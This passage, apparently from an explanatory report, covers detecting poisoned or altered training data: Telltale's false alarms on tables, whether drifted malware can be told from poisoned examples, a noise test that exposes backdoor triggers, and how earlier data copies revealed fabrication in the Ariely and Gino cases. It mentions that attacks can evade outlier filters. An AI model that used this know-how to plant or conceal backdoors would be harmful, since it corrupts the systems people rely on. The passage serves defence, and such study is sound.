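Gao and colleagues tested Telltale on pictures, sound and text, but not on tables. At a false-alarm rate of 1.24 per cent, it would flag about 120 rows of a clean table as large as the lender's, three times as many as somebody altered in the lender's table. It would also flag whole rows, so the reviewer would have to work out which cell was wrong. Telltale needs a model that learns in many passes, so it wouldn't work with a single decision tree.

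Attacks designed to evade outlier filters have got past several earlier filters, but Telltale detected 95.33 per cent of the poisoned images in the one such attack that Gao and colleagues tried.

### Drifted and poisoned malware

Unusual data may be new rather than poisoned. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024), Yudin, Reddy and colleagues tested whether a distance measure could tell new kinds of malware from poisoned examples, using 152,188 Android apps from 2015 and 2016. To imitate drift, they left small malware families out of the training data and treated them as new arrivals.

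The distance measure came from CADE, an existing method for detecting drift. CADE trains a neural network to place apps from the same family close together and apps from different families far apart. It treats an app as drifting if it is far from the centre of every known family. In this test, drifted and poisoned apps were both scattered throughout the space, so no distance threshold could separate them accurately. Yudin and colleagues based this finding mainly on a plot of the apps' positions and gave no error rate.

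Yudin and colleagues had more success with a different measurement. They repeatedly added noise to an example and recorded how much the model's output changed, expecting the noise to disrupt a trigger. In a separate test on network traffic, the output changed by about 225 per cent for poisoned examples, 150 per cent for traffic from Gmail, which the model had never seen, and 25 to 75 per cent for familiar traffic. When they left a different program out of training instead, the poisoned examples still stood out, but the output changed by similar amounts for new and familiar traffic.

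The noise test works only on a model that has already learned the backdoor, so it can't be used to check a table before training. An analyst can measure distance earlier, but can't tell from it why an example is unusual. If the lender opened a branch in a wealthy town, the new applicants might be further from the old ones than any of the 40 altered rows are.

### What an earlier version adds

Suppose two lenders have identical tables. In the first, applicant 2977 really earns $61,777. In the second, somebody changed the income from $35,900 to $61,777. Any test that uses only the table must give the same result for both lenders, because its input is the same. More data about other applicants can make the income look more or less likely, but it can't recover the old value. With a version saved before the change, the second lender can compare the applicant's current income with the earlier one.

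The mileage case shows how much difference this can make. Data Colada couldn't tell from the file who had fabricated the data. Dan Ariely, the only one of the paper's authors in contact with the insurer, said he had received the file from the company and had no further involvement with the data. In July 2023, *Did an honesty researcher fabricate data?* (Fountain, 2023) reported that the insurer, the Hartford, had found the data it originally sent, which covered only about 3,700 policies. The company said somebody had manipulated its data and added fabricated data.

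If the company's count is right, the comparison revealed more than the single file had. Data Colada believed the file had started with the 6,744 rows in the first font, but about 3,000 of those can't have come from the insurer either. The comparison also suggests that the data was changed after the company sent it, but doesn't identify who changed it.

Another study in the same 2012 paper allows a more direct comparison of the two approaches. Working from the published file alone, the bloggers had flagged nine of its 101 rows as suspicious. A forensic firm hired by Harvard later compared that file with one from a research assistant. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), in *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5*, report that the firm couldn't match 11 rows by participant number and experimental group, including every row the bloggers had flagged. But the firm also found that 52 per cent of responses contained entries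 that somebody had modified "without apparent cause", so the bloggers' analysis had missed most of the altered rows.

An earlier copy is useful only if people trust it. For a 2020 study, the same firm compared the posted data with the copy on the survey platform. It matched rows by each participant's written answers, so it didn't need participant numbers or row order. The comparison listed 168 altered rows. Francesca Gino, a co-author of both papers, disputes which copy is the original. She has suggested that the posted file may contain the real data and that someone with access to her account may have changed the platform's copy.

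Simmons (2024), in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, argues against this. He is one of three bloggers Gino sued, along with Harvard. Participants rated how "dirty" a networking event made them feel and also described it in their own words. Across the 104 rows where the ratings in the platform's copy differ from those in the posted file, the platform's ratings match the participants' words and the posted ratings contradict them. This is evidence that the platform's copy is genuine, but the check requires written answers that can be compared with the ratings. The lender's table has no such column. A hash published when the data was first collected would be more reliable.
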